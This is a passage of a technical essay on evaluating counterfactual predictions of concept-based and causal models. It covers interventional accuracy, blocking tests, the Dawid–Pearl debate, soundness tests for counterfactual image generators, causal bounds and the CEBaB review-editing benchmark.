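The other concepts keep their vectors. The draw uses the input X and the opposite label but not the actual vector M_j, so it doesn't recover the noise that produced M_j. Because the flow is invertible, one could recover that noise by running the flow backwards from M_j under the true label, then run it forwards under the opposite label, as with the lung-function results. That would be abduction, but the answer would still depend on assumptions about the flow. The flow also never trains on an input paired with the wrong label, so it has to extrapolate from similar inputs.

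One training penalty uses these vectors to test what Rountree and colleagues call necessity. For every absent concept, it swaps in a "present" vector and penalises any change in the output. This is meant to stop absent concepts from influencing the prediction, so that a list of the present concepts gives the real reasons for it.

This penalty discourages correct answers to what-if questions. If a healthy patient's bronchitis is switched from absent to present, her predicted probability of shortness of breath should rise from 0.1 to 0.9, but the penalty favours leaving it at 0.1. Other terms partly counteract the penalty by requiring the present concepts to produce the correct output and the effects of the concepts to add up.

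Rountree and colleagues evaluate the trained model without using the flow. They take concept vectors from other test cases with similar inputs, swap them in one group at a time and measure how much the output changes. In the aircraft task, the concepts that were present accounted for 94.5% of the effect, compared with 88.1% without the causal penalties and 50.0% in an earlier wrapper network. The earlier network identified the concepts nearly as accurately, so concept accuracy alone doesn't capture this difference.

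These effects are averages computed from other cases' vectors, and Rountree and colleagues leave real-world effects to future work. CCW-Net also has no arrows between concepts, so editing the patient's smoking value would not change her bronchitis value.

### Using what actually happened

*WhatIf* (November 2026), a robotics model, comes closer to the standard three steps. It predicts how objects would have moved if a robot had acted differently. It uses the situation before the action for ordinary predictions and adds the observed result for counterfactuals, so that it evaluates the alternative action with the mass, friction and disturbances that were actually present. None of the four concept-based models conditions its noise on an observed outcome in this way.

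It then adds the estimated difference between the two actions to the observed result, which cancels errors common to both predictions. In the lung-function example, a smoker who blew out 2.5 litres had U = −1 and would have blown out 3.1 litres as a non-smoker. If a model wrongly infers U = −0.8, it predicts 3.5 − 0.32 = 3.18 litres for her as a non-smoker and 2.60 litres as a smoker. Adding the difference of 0.58 litres to her observed 2.5 litres gives 3.08, which is much closer to 3.1 than the direct prediction of 3.18.

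This correction is only as accurate as the estimated difference. For the patient with bronchitis, a model that used the population rates in place of her noise would add 0.2 − 0.6 to her observed value of 1 and get 0.6, when the highest possible answer is 1/3. Better inference of the noise would still not resolve the ambiguity between mechanisms 1 and 2, and *WhatIf* states that its own setting has the same ambiguity.

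## Why does interventional accuracy say so little about counterfactual answers?

Designers of concept-based models mostly test edits by measuring interventional accuracy. They replace some predicted concepts with their true values and count how many of the remaining predictions are correct. Models that pass edits along a causal graph often do well. A high score means a model makes good use of corrections, which matters to a doctor who has spotted a misread scan. But it is very weak evidence that the model can correctly predict whether a patient with bronchitis would have been healthy had she never smoked.

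### How the test works

Each test case has recorded concepts and a recorded label. The experimenter runs the model, replaces one predicted concept per case with its recorded value, lets the model update its other predictions, and compares those with their recorded values. Repeating this with two concepts, then three, and so on gives a curve of accuracy against the number of corrections.

Suppose half of all patients smoke and the scans are too blurred to be useful. A model that has learned the population rates will predict that nobody has bronchitis, which is right for 60% of patients. When the experimenter fills in who smokes, the model predicts bronchitis only for the smokers, which is right for 60% of smokers and 80% of non-smokers, or 70% overall, a gain of 10 percentage points. A plain CBM would gain nothing on bronchitis, because correcting one of its concepts leaves the others unchanged.

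### Published results

The designers of three causal concept models ran the test in different ways:

| Model | Order of corrections | Predictions scored | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal CGM | Concepts with the most descendants first | Everything not yet corrected | About 15 points gained on CelebA after 7 corrections |
| C²BM | From the top of the graph down | Everything further down the graph | About 90% accuracy on odd versus even after correcting the number |
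| CNPC | From the top of the graph down | The label and, separately, the concepts | Leads of 23% and 24% on rotated images |

To test the Causal CGM, Dominici and colleagues first perturbed the inputs so that all the models made more mistakes. On CelebA's celebrity photographs, a plain CBM matched the Causal CGM's 15-point gain only after they had corrected all 11 concepts, which left only the label to score. Three or four corrections improved the Causal CGM's label predictions as much as eleven improved the plain CBM's.

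The comparison is slightly uneven. The experimenters corrected the plain CBM's worst-predicted concepts first, so after seven corrections the two models were no longer scored on the same labels. The gains are also measured from the perturbed predictions, so a model that the perturbation hurt more has more to regain. On CIFAR-10, the perturbation sometimes produced unfamiliar concept embeddings that made corrections less effective, which Dominici and colleagues give as part of the reason the Causal CGM did worse than the plain CBM there.

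The C²BM result comes from the coloured digits described earlier. De Felice and colleagues also tried correcting the colour, but this didn't help any of the models.

Chen and Zhao compared their circuit, the CNPC, with five other models on five datasets. On ordinary test data, the circuit led throughout on pairs of handwritten digits. The models performed about equally on the other datasets, though C²BM was slightly ahead on CelebA. The differences were larger when Chen and Zhao turned the test images upside down. The models then identified fewer than 20% of the digits correctly, down from over 92%. After one correction, the circuit's label accuracy was 23% above the next best model's. On CelebA, it led by 24% after two corrections.

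Part of a correction's effect comes from how the datasets were built. Chen and Zhao sampled the digits from a predefined causal network, so correcting one digit can help a model predict the other without using the image. On CelebA, each label was a combination of five attributes, so correcting all five determines the label. It is reasonable for a model to use these regularities when the images are unreliable, but they only describe how often values occur together.

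### The blocking test

Dominici and colleagues also tested whether a user can block one concept's influence on the label. They fixed a concept that lies between that concept and the label, changed the first concept, and measured how much the label prediction still changed. In the smoking example, this would mean fixing bronchitis, changing smoking, and checking the prediction for shortness of breath. The residual effect is the remaining change in the prediction, as a percentage of the change when nothing is fixed.

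The residual effect was 0% for the Causal CGM on all four datasets. On CelebA it was about 98% for a plain CBM and 106% for a concept embedding model, which represents each concept as a list of numbers.

These results follow from the models' designs. If every path from smoking to the label runs through bronchitis, fixing bronchitis must stop smoking from influencing the label. In a plain CBM, as in the hiring example, fixing one concept can't block another's influence on the label. The test confirms that the software follows its graph, which is a useful guarantee for someone who wants a decision not to depend on a sensitive attribute.

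The percentages don't show how large the effects were initially. On CelebA, the plain CBM's effect went from 5.58 percentage points to 5.46. The Causal CGM with a learned graph started at 0.04, so there was almost nothing to block. Its result on images of simple shapes is more impressive because the effect fell from 34 points to 0.

A model with a residual effect of 0 can also be wrong about the world. If smoking irritated the airways directly as well as causing bronchitis, smokers would be more breathless than non-smokers even when both had bronchitis. A model without a direct arrow from smoking to breathlessness would miss this difference and still have a residual effect of 0 on the blocking test.

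### Setting a concept to the value it already had

De Felice and colleagues point out that a ground-truth intervention is a special case of a do-intervention, in which the chosen value is the true one. That is correct, and it is also why the test is so easy to score. Making a smoker smoke changes nothing about her, so her bronchitis under that intervention is the bronchitis she actually has:

if S = s, then B_{S=s} = B

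The right-hand side is in the patient's record, so the experimenter never needs to know what would have happened under another value of S. The rule does not help when the edit contradicts the facts.

Since the correct answers are all recorded facts, a model scores best by reporting P(B | S, X), the probability of bronchitis given the scan and the corrected smoking status, which belongs to Pearl's first level, seeing. A model can even lose points by treating the correction as a do-intervention. Suppose the scans are blurred again and the experimenter corrects bronchitis instead of smoking. A model that uses correlations will predict that patients with bronchitis smoke and the others don't, which is right for 70% of them. A causal model cuts the arrow from S to B, so the correction doesn't change its estimate for smoking and its accuracy stays at 50%.

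Experiments that correct concepts from the top of the graph down, and score only what lies below, don't test this case. De Felice and colleagues consider it an advantage that C²BM, unlike a correlation-based model, changes only causally related concepts. That is right for a do-intervention, but when someone corrects a concept, correlations are legitimate evidence about the other concepts.

Interventional accuracy can also rank two models in the wrong order for counterfactual queries. With clear scans, the model that computes bronchitis from inflammation on the scan and ignores smoking scores 100% on bronchitis after any correction. Yet it implies that the patient would certainly have been ill without smoking, while the probability consistent with the data is at most 1/3. A model that ignores the scan and uses only the population rates scores 70%. Its answer of 0.2 may also be wrong, but it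 is consistent with the data.

Tests with real users also use only the recorded facts. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) asked 705 people to identify fraudulent emails or tell apart two species of sparrow. About a quarter could change the model's concepts, and they changed wrong values more often than right ones (33% against 5% for the birds, 22% against 9% for the emails). With the birds, people were right more often when they had changed a concept (88% against 79%), but with the emails it made no difference.

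Bogani and colleagues say that part of the appeal of CBMs is that people can explore other concept values. Some people who changed a correct value may have been doing that, but the study scored only whether their final classification matched the recorded label.

### Two outcomes of one patient

Testing a do-intervention properly requires cases in which the value actually changes, which a randomised trial provides for people. For a known network such as Asia, an experimenter can set smoking to "no" for everyone, sample 10,000 new patients, and compare their rate of bronchitis with the model's prediction. This test is harder than interventional accuracy and would detect a model with the arrow between smoking and bronchitis reversed. But it compares groups, and the patients who don't smoke are different people from those who do.

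A counterfactual query about one patient involves her outcome with smoking and her outcome without it, but only one of them occurs. Shpitser and Pearl (2012) point out in *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested* that nobody can run an experiment in which the same person both gets and does not get a treatment.

Some counterfactual questions can nevertheless be answered from experiments. One is how common bronchitis would have been among smokers if they had never smoked. If nobody smoked, the overall rate would be an average over today's non-smokers, whose rate a survey shows, and today's smokers, whose rate is the unknown. A trial gives the overall rate, and solving for the unknown gives:

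P(B_{S=0}=1 | S=1) = [P(B=1 | do(S=0)) − P(B=1, S=0)] / P(S=1) = (0.2 − 0.1) / 0.5 = 0.2

This works for any cause with two values, whatever the causal graph. It fails when the question is about a smoker who became ill, because the answer then depends on how often particular outcomes with and without smoking would occur in the same person. Shpitser and Pearl note that even the results of every possible experiment do not determine this without a further assumption, such as monotonicity.

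They also provide an algorithm that separates the two kinds of question. It represents the actual world and the imagined ones in a single graph, with the same noise feeding all of them, and merges any variables that must be equal. It then either expresses the answer in terms of experimental results or reports that the graph and the experiments do not determine it. Someone evaluating a concept-based model could run it first to learn whether any experiment could check the model's answer.

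Now take two models with the correct graph, one built on mechanism 1 and the other on mechanism 2, and give them all the tests so far:

| Test | Mechanism 1 | Mechanism 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on bronchitis after correcting smoking, blurred scans | 70% | 70% |
| Rate of bronchitis if everyone smoked | 60% | 60% |
| Rate of bronchitis if nobody smoked | 20% | 20% |
| Effect of smoking on breathlessness with bronchitis fixed | 0 | 0 |
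| Chance that the patient would have been ill without smoking | 1/3 | 0 |

Clearer scans would not separate them. After a correction to S, each model's estimate for bronchitis is

P(B | S, X) ∝ P(B | S) × P(X | S, B)

Both models have the same rates of bronchitis and the same description of how scans are produced, so they give the same estimate for every patient. They would still score the same with more test images, harder images or a different order of corrections.

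### Dawid's objection

If no experiment can distinguish two models, it may not matter which is right. The statistician Philip Dawid made a similar argument in *Causal inference without counterfactuals* (2000). He wrote that nobody can observe what would have happened or check the assumptions people make about it, although their conclusions may depend on those assumptions. He considered counterfactuals unnecessary and potentially misleading for predicting the effects of an action, and proposed comparing the probable results of each available choice instead.

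Dawid also stated a principle he called Jeffreys's law: models that no observation can distinguish should lead to the same conclusions. Mechanisms 1 and 2 lead to different conclusions about the patient, so a statistician who follows this principle would reject both 1/3 and 0 as answers.

For many uses of a concept-based model, following Dawid's advice has no drawback. A doctor deciding whether to urge patients to stop smoking needs only the rates with and without smoking, and both models give those correctly.

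### Blame and fairness

Other decisions depend on what would have happened. Dawid himself accepted that counterfactuals matter when someone asks what caused an outcome that has already occurred. Dawid and Musio (2021), in *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects*, develop this exception with a lawsuit in which more than three thousand women sued Pfizer, claiming that its cholesterol drug Lipitor had given them diabetes. The women had to show that the drug can cause diabetes and that it had caused theirs. The court found that the first claim could be considered only for the highest dose, and that the two women whose cases it examined closely had not shown that Lipitor caused their diabetes.

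Dawid and Musio distinguish four questions about a woman they call Juanita:

- She has started taking Lipitor. Is she likely to develop diabetes?
- She has developed diabetes. Did she take Lipitor?
- She is considering Lipitor. What should she do?
- She took Lipitor and developed diabetes. Was the drug the reason?

Interventional accuracy covers the first two questions, in which a model uses known facts to estimate unknown ones. A trial can inform the third. In the last question, both events are known and only the connection between them is in doubt, so the record has no missing entry to compare with a model's answer. The plaintiff in Tian and Pearl's invented lawsuit similarly objects that the manufacturer's trial describes the drug's effect on all patients, not on people like the man who chose to take it and died.

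Fairness to an individual can raise the same kind of question. A woman refused a bank loan may ask whether the bank would have accepted her if she had been a man. If she means only the gender entry in the bank's model, anyone with access to the model can change that entry and check the result. Dominici and colleagues recommend causal CGMs for such checks, giving the example of a model that uses gender to predict income. But if she means that her income and career would also have been different, the answer depends on her life as well as the model, and neither interventional accuracy nor the blocking test is relevant to it.

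### Can assumptions about mechanisms be tested?

In *Comment*, a reply published alongside Dawid's article, Pearl rejected the claim that assumptions about counterfactuals cannot be tested. For example, comparing a trial with a survey can show that monotonicity is false. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), a textbook, agrees with Dawid that the joint distribution of a person's two outcomes is metaphysical, but disagrees that the distribution of each outcome on its own is. In the smoking example, experiments can measure the rates of 60% and 20%, but they can only set limits on the share of people who would be ill either way.

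Pearl also proposed a direct test for conditions that come and go. Suppose someone takes aspirin and her headache disappears. In Pearl's view, the claim that it would have stayed without aspirin amounts to a prediction about her next headache. If the same people have many headaches and take aspirin for only some of them, researchers can check whether people it seemed to help once are more likely than average to benefit again. This assumes that people do not change between headaches. The test works well for aspirin but not for smoking, because researchers cannot restore a smoker's lungs and have her live the same twenty years without cigarettes.

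More generally, he argues that a counterfactual conclusion either has no practical consequences, in which case getting it wrong does no harm, or has consequences that provide a way to test it. The second claim is less convincing for lawsuits, because a verdict can cost a company millions, yet nothing that happens afterwards shows whether the patient would have been ill anyway.

Part of the dispute is about chance. *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (2025) traces it to Pearl's view that adding unobserved variables can make any probabilistic model deterministic, and that these variables can always be understood as something real. Dawid denies this. If a smoker's getting bronchitis is partly a matter of pure chance, there may be no fixed U for abduction to recover. Data on a person's repeated headaches could show how often aspirin helps them, but not whether a particular headache would have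 passed without it. The paper offers a separate account of counterfactuals for cases in which no realistic deterministic version exists.

In *A Conversation with A. Philip Dawid* (2023), Dawid repeats his main worry, that people who think they have found an answer are often just getting back the arbitrary assumptions they put in. He also admits that he hasn't been able to escape counterfactuals, "which annoys me".

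Both sides can accept a range as the answer. *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (2013), which discusses lawsuits over a drug withdrawn because of its side effects, concludes that even ideal data usually narrow the probability that the drug was to blame only to a range. For the patient with bronchitis, the range is 0 to 1/3 whether mechanism 1 or mechanism 2 is true, so it satisfies Jeffreys's law. A concept-based model that reports a single number within that range has added an assumption, and no interventional accuracy score can show whether that assumption is right.

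## What can be checked without knowing the true answer?

Nobody can observe whether a patient who smokes would have had bronchitis as a non-smoker, but some answers to counterfactual questions are wrong whatever the truth is. For example, if a user asks how a scan would have looked with nothing changed, the model must return the same scan. Researchers who generate counterfactual images rely heavily on tests like this. They can also check whether a model's answers fall within the limits set by data from trials and surveys. This check can rule out a model that passes every image test.

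### Composition, effectiveness and reversibility

*Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models* treats an image generator as a black box f. Its inputs are an image x, the attributes pa that the image has (short for "parents", because they cause the image), and the attributes pa* that it should have instead. The output is a new image, f(x, pa, pa*). The paper derives three tests from properties that hold in every SCM:

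- Composition: setting the attributes to the values they already have must return the original image. The error is d(x, f(x, pa, pa)), where d is a distance between images.
- Effectiveness: the new image must show the requested value. The error for attribute k is d_k(R_k(f_k(x, pa_k, pa*_k)), pa*_k). Here f_k changes attribute k alone, R_k is a program that reads the attribute from an image, and d_k compares two values of it.
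- Reversibility: changing the attributes and then changing them back must return the original image. The error is d(x, f(f(x, pa, pa*), pa*, pa)).

The simplest choice of d is the average difference in brightness between matching pixels. Many later studies also use LPIPS, a neural-network-based distance that matches human judgments of similarity more closely. R_k is usually a classifier.

The paper tried the tests on models of handwritten digits in random colours, including two that were deliberately bad. The table shows the results of changing the digit.

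| Model | Composition error | New digit recognised | Reversibility error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns the input unchanged | 0 | 10.5% | 0 |
| Ignores the input and draws a new image | 19.0 | 97.1% | 19.0 |
| Variational autoencoder (VAE) | 6.0 | 98.7% | 7.7 |

A model that returns its input unchanged gets a perfect score on two of the three tests. *Counterfactual Generative Modeling with Variational Causal Inference* (2024) makes the same point and concludes that the tests cannot identify the best model unless one model clearly wins on all three. Repeating a test can reveal failures that develop more slowly. After ten rounds with no change requested, the VAE's composition error had risen to 17.4, so its output resembled the original little more than a random new image would.

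### What the benchmarks found

In *Benchmarking Counterfactual Image Generation*, Melistas, Spyrou and colleagues (2024) compared three kinds of image generator on digits, celebrity faces and brain scans. The generators were a VAE, a hierarchical VAE (HVAE), which stores information about the image at several levels of detail, and a generative adversarial network (GAN), which is trained to produce images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. The HVAE did best on most measures. Its composition error on the brain scans was 3.4, against 18.9 for the VAE and 24.3 for the GAN. When the researchers changed a digit, a classifier recognised the new digit in 97% of the HVAE's images, 78% of the VAE's and 45% of the GAN's.

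Later benchmarks mostly found a trade-off. *Evaluation of 3D Counterfactual Brain MRI Generation* (Sun, Peng and colleagues, 2025) tested six models that change the size of one brain region. The HVAE reproduced scans almost perfectly even after ten passes, and its error after undoing an edit was only 0.003. The plain VAE produced blurry scans but came closer to the requested sizes. Its average error for the frontal lobe was 0.028, compared with 0.065 for the HVAE, on a scale from −1 to 1. All six models also changed regions that should have stayed the same.

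Diffusion models have a setting called guidance, which controls how strongly the image is pushed towards the requested attributes. In *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction*, Rasal, Kori and colleagues (2025) added or removed glasses in photographs of faces. Strong guidance raised the effectiveness score for glasses from 94.1 to 99.3 out of 100, but it also raised the reversibility error from 0.08 to 0.30. In their test on digits, an older diffusion model had the lowest reversibility error because most of its edits failed, and a classifier recognised the requested digit in only 17% of its images.

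Guidance can also strengthen attributes that the edit was not meant to change. Xia, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance*, edited the patient's sex in chest X-rays. Ordinary guidance made the other attributes 10.7 points easier for a classifier to detect. Guiding the edited attribute separately reduced this increase to 0.6 points. Measuring effectiveness only for the edited attribute would not have revealed the difference.

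*Inversion-Free High-Dimensional Counterfactual Inference* (Vishnubhatla, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of enlarging the fluid-filled ventricles in brain scans, using the same trained network. Turning the scan into noise and regenerating it produced 82.1% of the requested change, while editing the scan directly produced 46.8%. But the first method recovered the original scan less closely when the edit was undone, with an LPIPS distance of 0.43 compared with 0.05 for the second. One of the paper's face models also gave many different people similar-looking faces. Neither effectiveness nor distance from the original reveals this failure, because the faces had the requested attribute and were about as far from the originals as a real edit of each person would be.

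Some studies test whether the images are useful. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* describes classifiers that had learned to detect fluid around the lungs partly from the angle of the X-ray. Adding counterfactual images from the other angle to the training data reduced this reliance without making the classifiers less accurate. The images only have to break the link between angle and disease to do this, even if they don't show what a second X-ray of the same patient would have looked like.

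### Mechanisms 1 and 2 both pass

For the patient who smokes and has bronchitis, a composition test sets S to 1, its actual value. Abduction leaves only values of U below 0.6, and every smoker with such a value is ill under both mechanisms, so she still has bronchitis. Tian and Pearl call the rule behind this test the consistency condition, and the same rule made interventional accuracy easy to score. An effectiveness test sets S to 0 and checks that S is 0. Both mechanisms pass both tests, so the tests cannot show whether 1/3 or 0 is the correct answer.

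Drawing the scan does not show which mechanism is right. Vishnubhatla and colleagues divide a generator into a part that works out the new attributes and a part that draws an image with them. They prove that if two drawing methods always deliver the requested attributes, no score computed from the attributes can distinguish the methods. Effectiveness is also measured against the model's own list of attributes. A model built on mechanism 1 would request an inflamed scan for a third of patients like this one, and a model built on mechanism 2 would never request one, but both would score 100% if they drew what they requested. The validity of a counterfactual explanation likewise compares a model's output with a request.

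The three properties are complete, meaning that they characterise the counterfactuals of causal models in general. Mechanisms 1 and 2 are both causal models, so both satisfy the properties, and checking them cannot distinguish one mechanism from the other. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues suggest a stricter version of composition, which compares a series of edits with a single edit that has the same end point. Both mechanisms would also pass this test, as long as the patient's noise carries over from one edit to the next.

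### When undoing an edit fails

Now suppose that the noise does not carry over. Under mechanism 1, a model moves the patient to "non-smoker, no bronchitis", which happens in two cases out of three. A second edit makes her a smoker again, and the model has to infer her noise afresh from the edited case. A healthy non-smoker can have any U from 0.2 to 1, and smokers are ill only when U is below 0.6. She therefore regains her bronchitis with probability

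(0.6 − 0.2) / (1 − 0.2) = 0.5

In the remaining third of cases, she still has bronchitis as a non-smoker, so her U is below 0.2 and she certainly has it again as a smoker. The round trip therefore restores her illness with probability 2/3 × 0.5 + 1/3 × 1 = 2/3, even though the model has the mechanism exactly right.

The same calculation for every kind of patient gives the chance that the round trip restores the original bronchitis status:

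| Patient at the start | Mechanism 1 | Mechanism 2 | Bronchitis left unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoker with bronchitis | 0.67 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Smoker without bronchitis | 0.50 | 0.63 | 1 |
| Non-smoker with bronchitis | 0.33 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Non-smoker without bronchitis | 0.83 | 0.88 | 1 |

Mechanism 2 scores higher in every row, and would still score higher if all the patients came from mechanism 1. A plain CBM, which leaves bronchitis unchanged, gets a perfect score.

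The test assumes that the mechanism is invertible. If it is, inferring the noise from the edited case gives the same value as before, so reversing the edit must restore the original. *Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models* states this assumption and adds that in most real situations it is hard to know whether it holds. It can't hold for bronchitis, because no invertible mechanism produces rates of 60% and 20%.

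The name "reversibility" is also confusing because it originally referred to a property of SCMs that concerns feedback loops. *High Fidelity Image Counterfactuals with Probabilistic Causal Models* (2023) notes that this property follows from composition when the graph has no loops, so Mechanism 1 satisfies it but fails the image test. Melistas and colleagues left the reversibility test out of their benchmark because edits cannot always be undone. *Causal-Adapter* (2025), which follows their protocol, reports composition and effectiveness but not reversibility.

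Even where the assumption holds, the test may not identify the right mechanism. For the smoker who blew out 2.5 litres, the mechanism that preserves ranks predicts 3.1 litres as a non-smoker, while the one that reverses ranks for non-smokers predicts 3.9. Both return her to 2.5 litres when she is a smoker again.

### Who reads the edited image?

An effectiveness score depends on the classifier as well as the generator. Melistas and colleagues acknowledge that they assume their classifiers work as desired. In some models, their scores for baldness were low whichever attribute they edited. They explain this by the small number of bald people in the training data.

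The experiment with coloured digits shows how large the effect can be. In one version of the training data, each digit had its own colour, with a few exceptions. A classifier trained on this data recognised 90.7% of digits in randomly coloured images, compared with 99.2% for one trained on random colours. Resampling the data to weaken the link between digit and colour raised accuracy to 96.7%.

In another version there were no exceptions, so some combinations of digit and colour never occurred. One VAE's effectiveness at changing the digit was 98.9% when measured with the classifier trained on random colours and 48.3% with the one trained on the linked data. The paper reports that the models' overall ranking changed by less than one place on average. But on effectiveness at changing the digit, the model that had ranked last of six ranked first, though its results varied a lot between training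 runs.

Suppose a classifier must predict smoking from scans that show only inflammation. If half the population smokes, three quarters of inflamed scans come from smokers, so the classifier labels every inflamed scan "smoker" and every clear one "non-smoker". When a correct model turns smokers into non-smokers, 20% of them should have bronchitis. The classifier labels their scans "smoker", so those edits count as failures. The correct model therefore scores 80%, while a model that removed everybody's bronchitis along with their smoking would score 100%.

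### Refuting a model with bounds

In the example with four types of patient, the data limit the answer for a smoker with bronchitis to between 0 and 1/3. A plain CBM answers 1, so it is wrong under every mechanism that fits the data. Showing this requires no counterfactual observations.

With both a trial and a survey, the check works even if a hidden cause affects smoking and bronchitis. *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) restates general bounds by Ang Li and Judea Pearl for this situation. Let q be the share of the population who smoke, have bronchitis and would have had it anyway. Then q is at most the smaller of

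P(B=1 | do(S=0)) − P(S=0, B=1) and P(S=1, B=1)

and at least the larger of 0 and

P(B=1 | do(S=0)) + P(S=1, B=1) − 1 + P(S=0) − P(S=0, B=1)

If half the population smokes, the upper limit is the smaller of 0.2 − 0.1 and 0.3, which is 0.1. The second expression for the lower limit is 0.2 + 0.3 − 1 + 0.5 − 0.1 = −0.1, so the lower limit is 0. Dividing both limits by the 0.3 of the population who smoke and are ill gives a range from 0 to 1/3.

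The range depends on the trial result. In the earlier example where dusty work caused all the bronchitis and smoking had no effect, a survey finds the same 60% and 20%, but a trial would find that 40% of people have bronchitis if nobody smokes. The range is then 1/3 to 1. The CBM's answer of 1 falls within this range and is correct in that example.

A single answer of 1 may also be correct, because a scan might show that a particular patient was unusually vulnerable. The bounds apply to averages, so to use them, an evaluator can set smoking to 0 for every smoker in the test data and average the model's probabilities of bronchitis. The table gives this average for several models, assuming the trial result of 20%. The circuit is Chen and Zhao's, with α = 0.9 and an encoder that predicts each patient's bronchitis status with 99% confidence.

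| Model | Smokers with bronchitis | Smokers without | All smokers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed by the data | 0 to 0.33 | 0 to 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Plain CBM | 1 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Circuit | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Population rate for everyone | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Mechanism 1 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Mechanism 2 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

The last column is stricter than the other two because the trial and the survey together determine the average over all smokers exactly. The circuit's answers lie within both ranges but don't give this average, so they can't all be correct counterfactuals. This doesn't count against using the circuit for corrections. In a real evaluation, the rates are estimated from samples, so a model fails only if it misses the average by more than sampling error can explain.

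Additional data can rule out more models. In the trial that reported results for gene carriers separately, the result that supported monotonicity fixed the average answer for smokers with bronchitis at 1/3, which would rule out mechanism 2. Sani, Mastakouri and Janzing (2023), in *Bounding probabilities of causation through the causal marginal problem*, tighten bounds by requiring SCMs built from separate datasets to give consistent counterfactual answers.

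If the bounds are still too wide, one proposal is to use the SCM with the highest entropy, roughly the one that adds the least information beyond the data. If we apply this rule to the shares of the four types of patient, a person's outcome with smoking becomes independent of her outcome without it. The answer for the patient would then be 0.2, the same as for anyone else, because her bronchitis would not count as evidence that she is vulnerable.

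## What happens when the true counterfactual is written by people or generated by a known process?

Composition tests, effectiveness tests and bounds can expose wrong answers, but they don't give the right answer for a particular case. To get one, some researchers ask people to write the alternative version of the case. Others generate artificial data from mechanisms they chose themselves, so the right answer is known. Most of this work uses text, which people and language models can rewrite far more easily than they can alter a chest scan.

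### Restaurant reviews rewritten by hand

Abraham and colleagues built the CEBaB benchmark from 2,299 reviews on the restaurant-booking site OpenTable. A review can be positive or negative about each of four concepts (food, service, ambiance and noise), or not mention it. Crowdworkers edited the reviews to meet a given goal, such as making the service positive, while keeping everything else the same. For example, the waiter in "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" might become friendly. Five workers then labelled the concepts in each text, and five gave it an overall rating of one to five stars. The finished benchmark has 15,089 texts, and in 99% of the edits a majority of workers read the changed concept as intended.

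The benchmark tests explanation methods, which predict how much a concept affects a given model's output. Each edit gives an estimate of the ICaCE, the effect of changing a concept in a single case. If m is the model, x the original review and x′ the edited one, then:

estimated ICaCE = m(x′) − m(x)

The models in CEBaB output a probability for each star rating, so the effect is a list of five changes. An explanation method sees x but not x′, and has to predict the list. Its error is the average distance between its prediction and the estimate, measured in three ways:

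- Cosine distance compares only the directions of the two effects.
- Norm difference compares only their sizes.
- L2 distance is the straight-line distance between them, so it reflects both.

Abraham and colleagues used simple matching as a baseline. To predict the effect of better service, this method finds another diner's review with good service and the same labels for food, ambiance and noise, then compares the model's outputs on the two reviews. The table gives errors for explaining BERT, a widely used language model that they had trained to predict star ratings.

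| Method | Cosine | Norm difference | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.94 |
| Simple matching | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.81 |
| S-Learner | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| INLP | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| CausaLM | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.86 |
| TCAV | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.82 |

No method estimated the size of effects better than matching, and only INLP, which erases a concept from the model's internal representation, did slightly better on direction. S-Learner had the lowest L2 error. It predicts the four concepts from the text and the model's output from the concepts, so it is effectively a CBM trained to imitate another model. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because matching and S-Learner use the concept's new value, while INLP, CausaLM and TCAV do not.

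### Methods that learn from the edits

Later methods improved on these scores by using counterfactual texts. Wu, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations*, trained a second network to imitate the first, including how its output changes when someone edits a review. Training on pairs of matched reviews reduced the L2 error for BERT from 0.74 to 0.63, and training on human edits reduced it to 0.45.

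Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals*, asked ChatGPT to rewrite each review, telling it which concept to change and which to leave alone. Averaged over the three distances and five sentiment models, the error was 0.30 when the prompt included three examples, compared with 0.58 for simple matching. T5, a much smaller language model, had the lowest error, 0.28, after training on human edits. Gat and colleagues concluded that generated counterfactuals were the best available explanations for models whose internals are hidden.

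These methods may have improved partly by learning to imitate the crowdworkers, whose texts serve as the correct answers. Gat and colleagues also developed a matching method, which had an error of 0.52. When they added the human edits to the reviews it could choose from, the error fell to 0.09, because the method could then usually select the correct answer or a review very close to it.

### Why a human edit is not a structural counterfactual

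A structural counterfactual is generated from a fully known structural causal model (SCM) by keeping the noise fixed and changing one variable. Human edits differ from structural counterfactuals in two ways.

When a person writes the counterfactual, the noise behind the original review changes. Wu and colleagues divide this noise into the visit to the restaurant and the circumstances of writing about it. A crowdworker was not at the restaurant and does not write exactly as the diner would. CEBaB contains 176 pairs of different edits made to the same review with the same goal. In most of these pairs, the majority ratings differed by at most one star, and Abraham and colleagues consider the impact minor. But changing the restaurant's noise level from bad to good raised ratings by only 0.72 stars on average, so a one-star gap between two versions of the same edit is large by comparison.

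Some edits change more than the intended concept. For example, two edits of one review were meant to change how it described ambiance. One says "We hated our afternoon at Shorebreak!" and the other says the writer loved it. Workers labelled ambiance as negative in the first and not mentioned in the second, as intended. But the rating rose from one star to five, whereas the average effect of that change in ambiance was 0.91 stars.

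The other difference is that the edits omit a concept's effects on other concepts. A loud dining room may also spoil the ambiance, so a quieter evening might have improved both. A worker who has to change only the noise will leave the complaint about ambiance in place. This is a legitimate way to measure the direct effect of noise, but it doesn't show what would have happened on a quieter evening.

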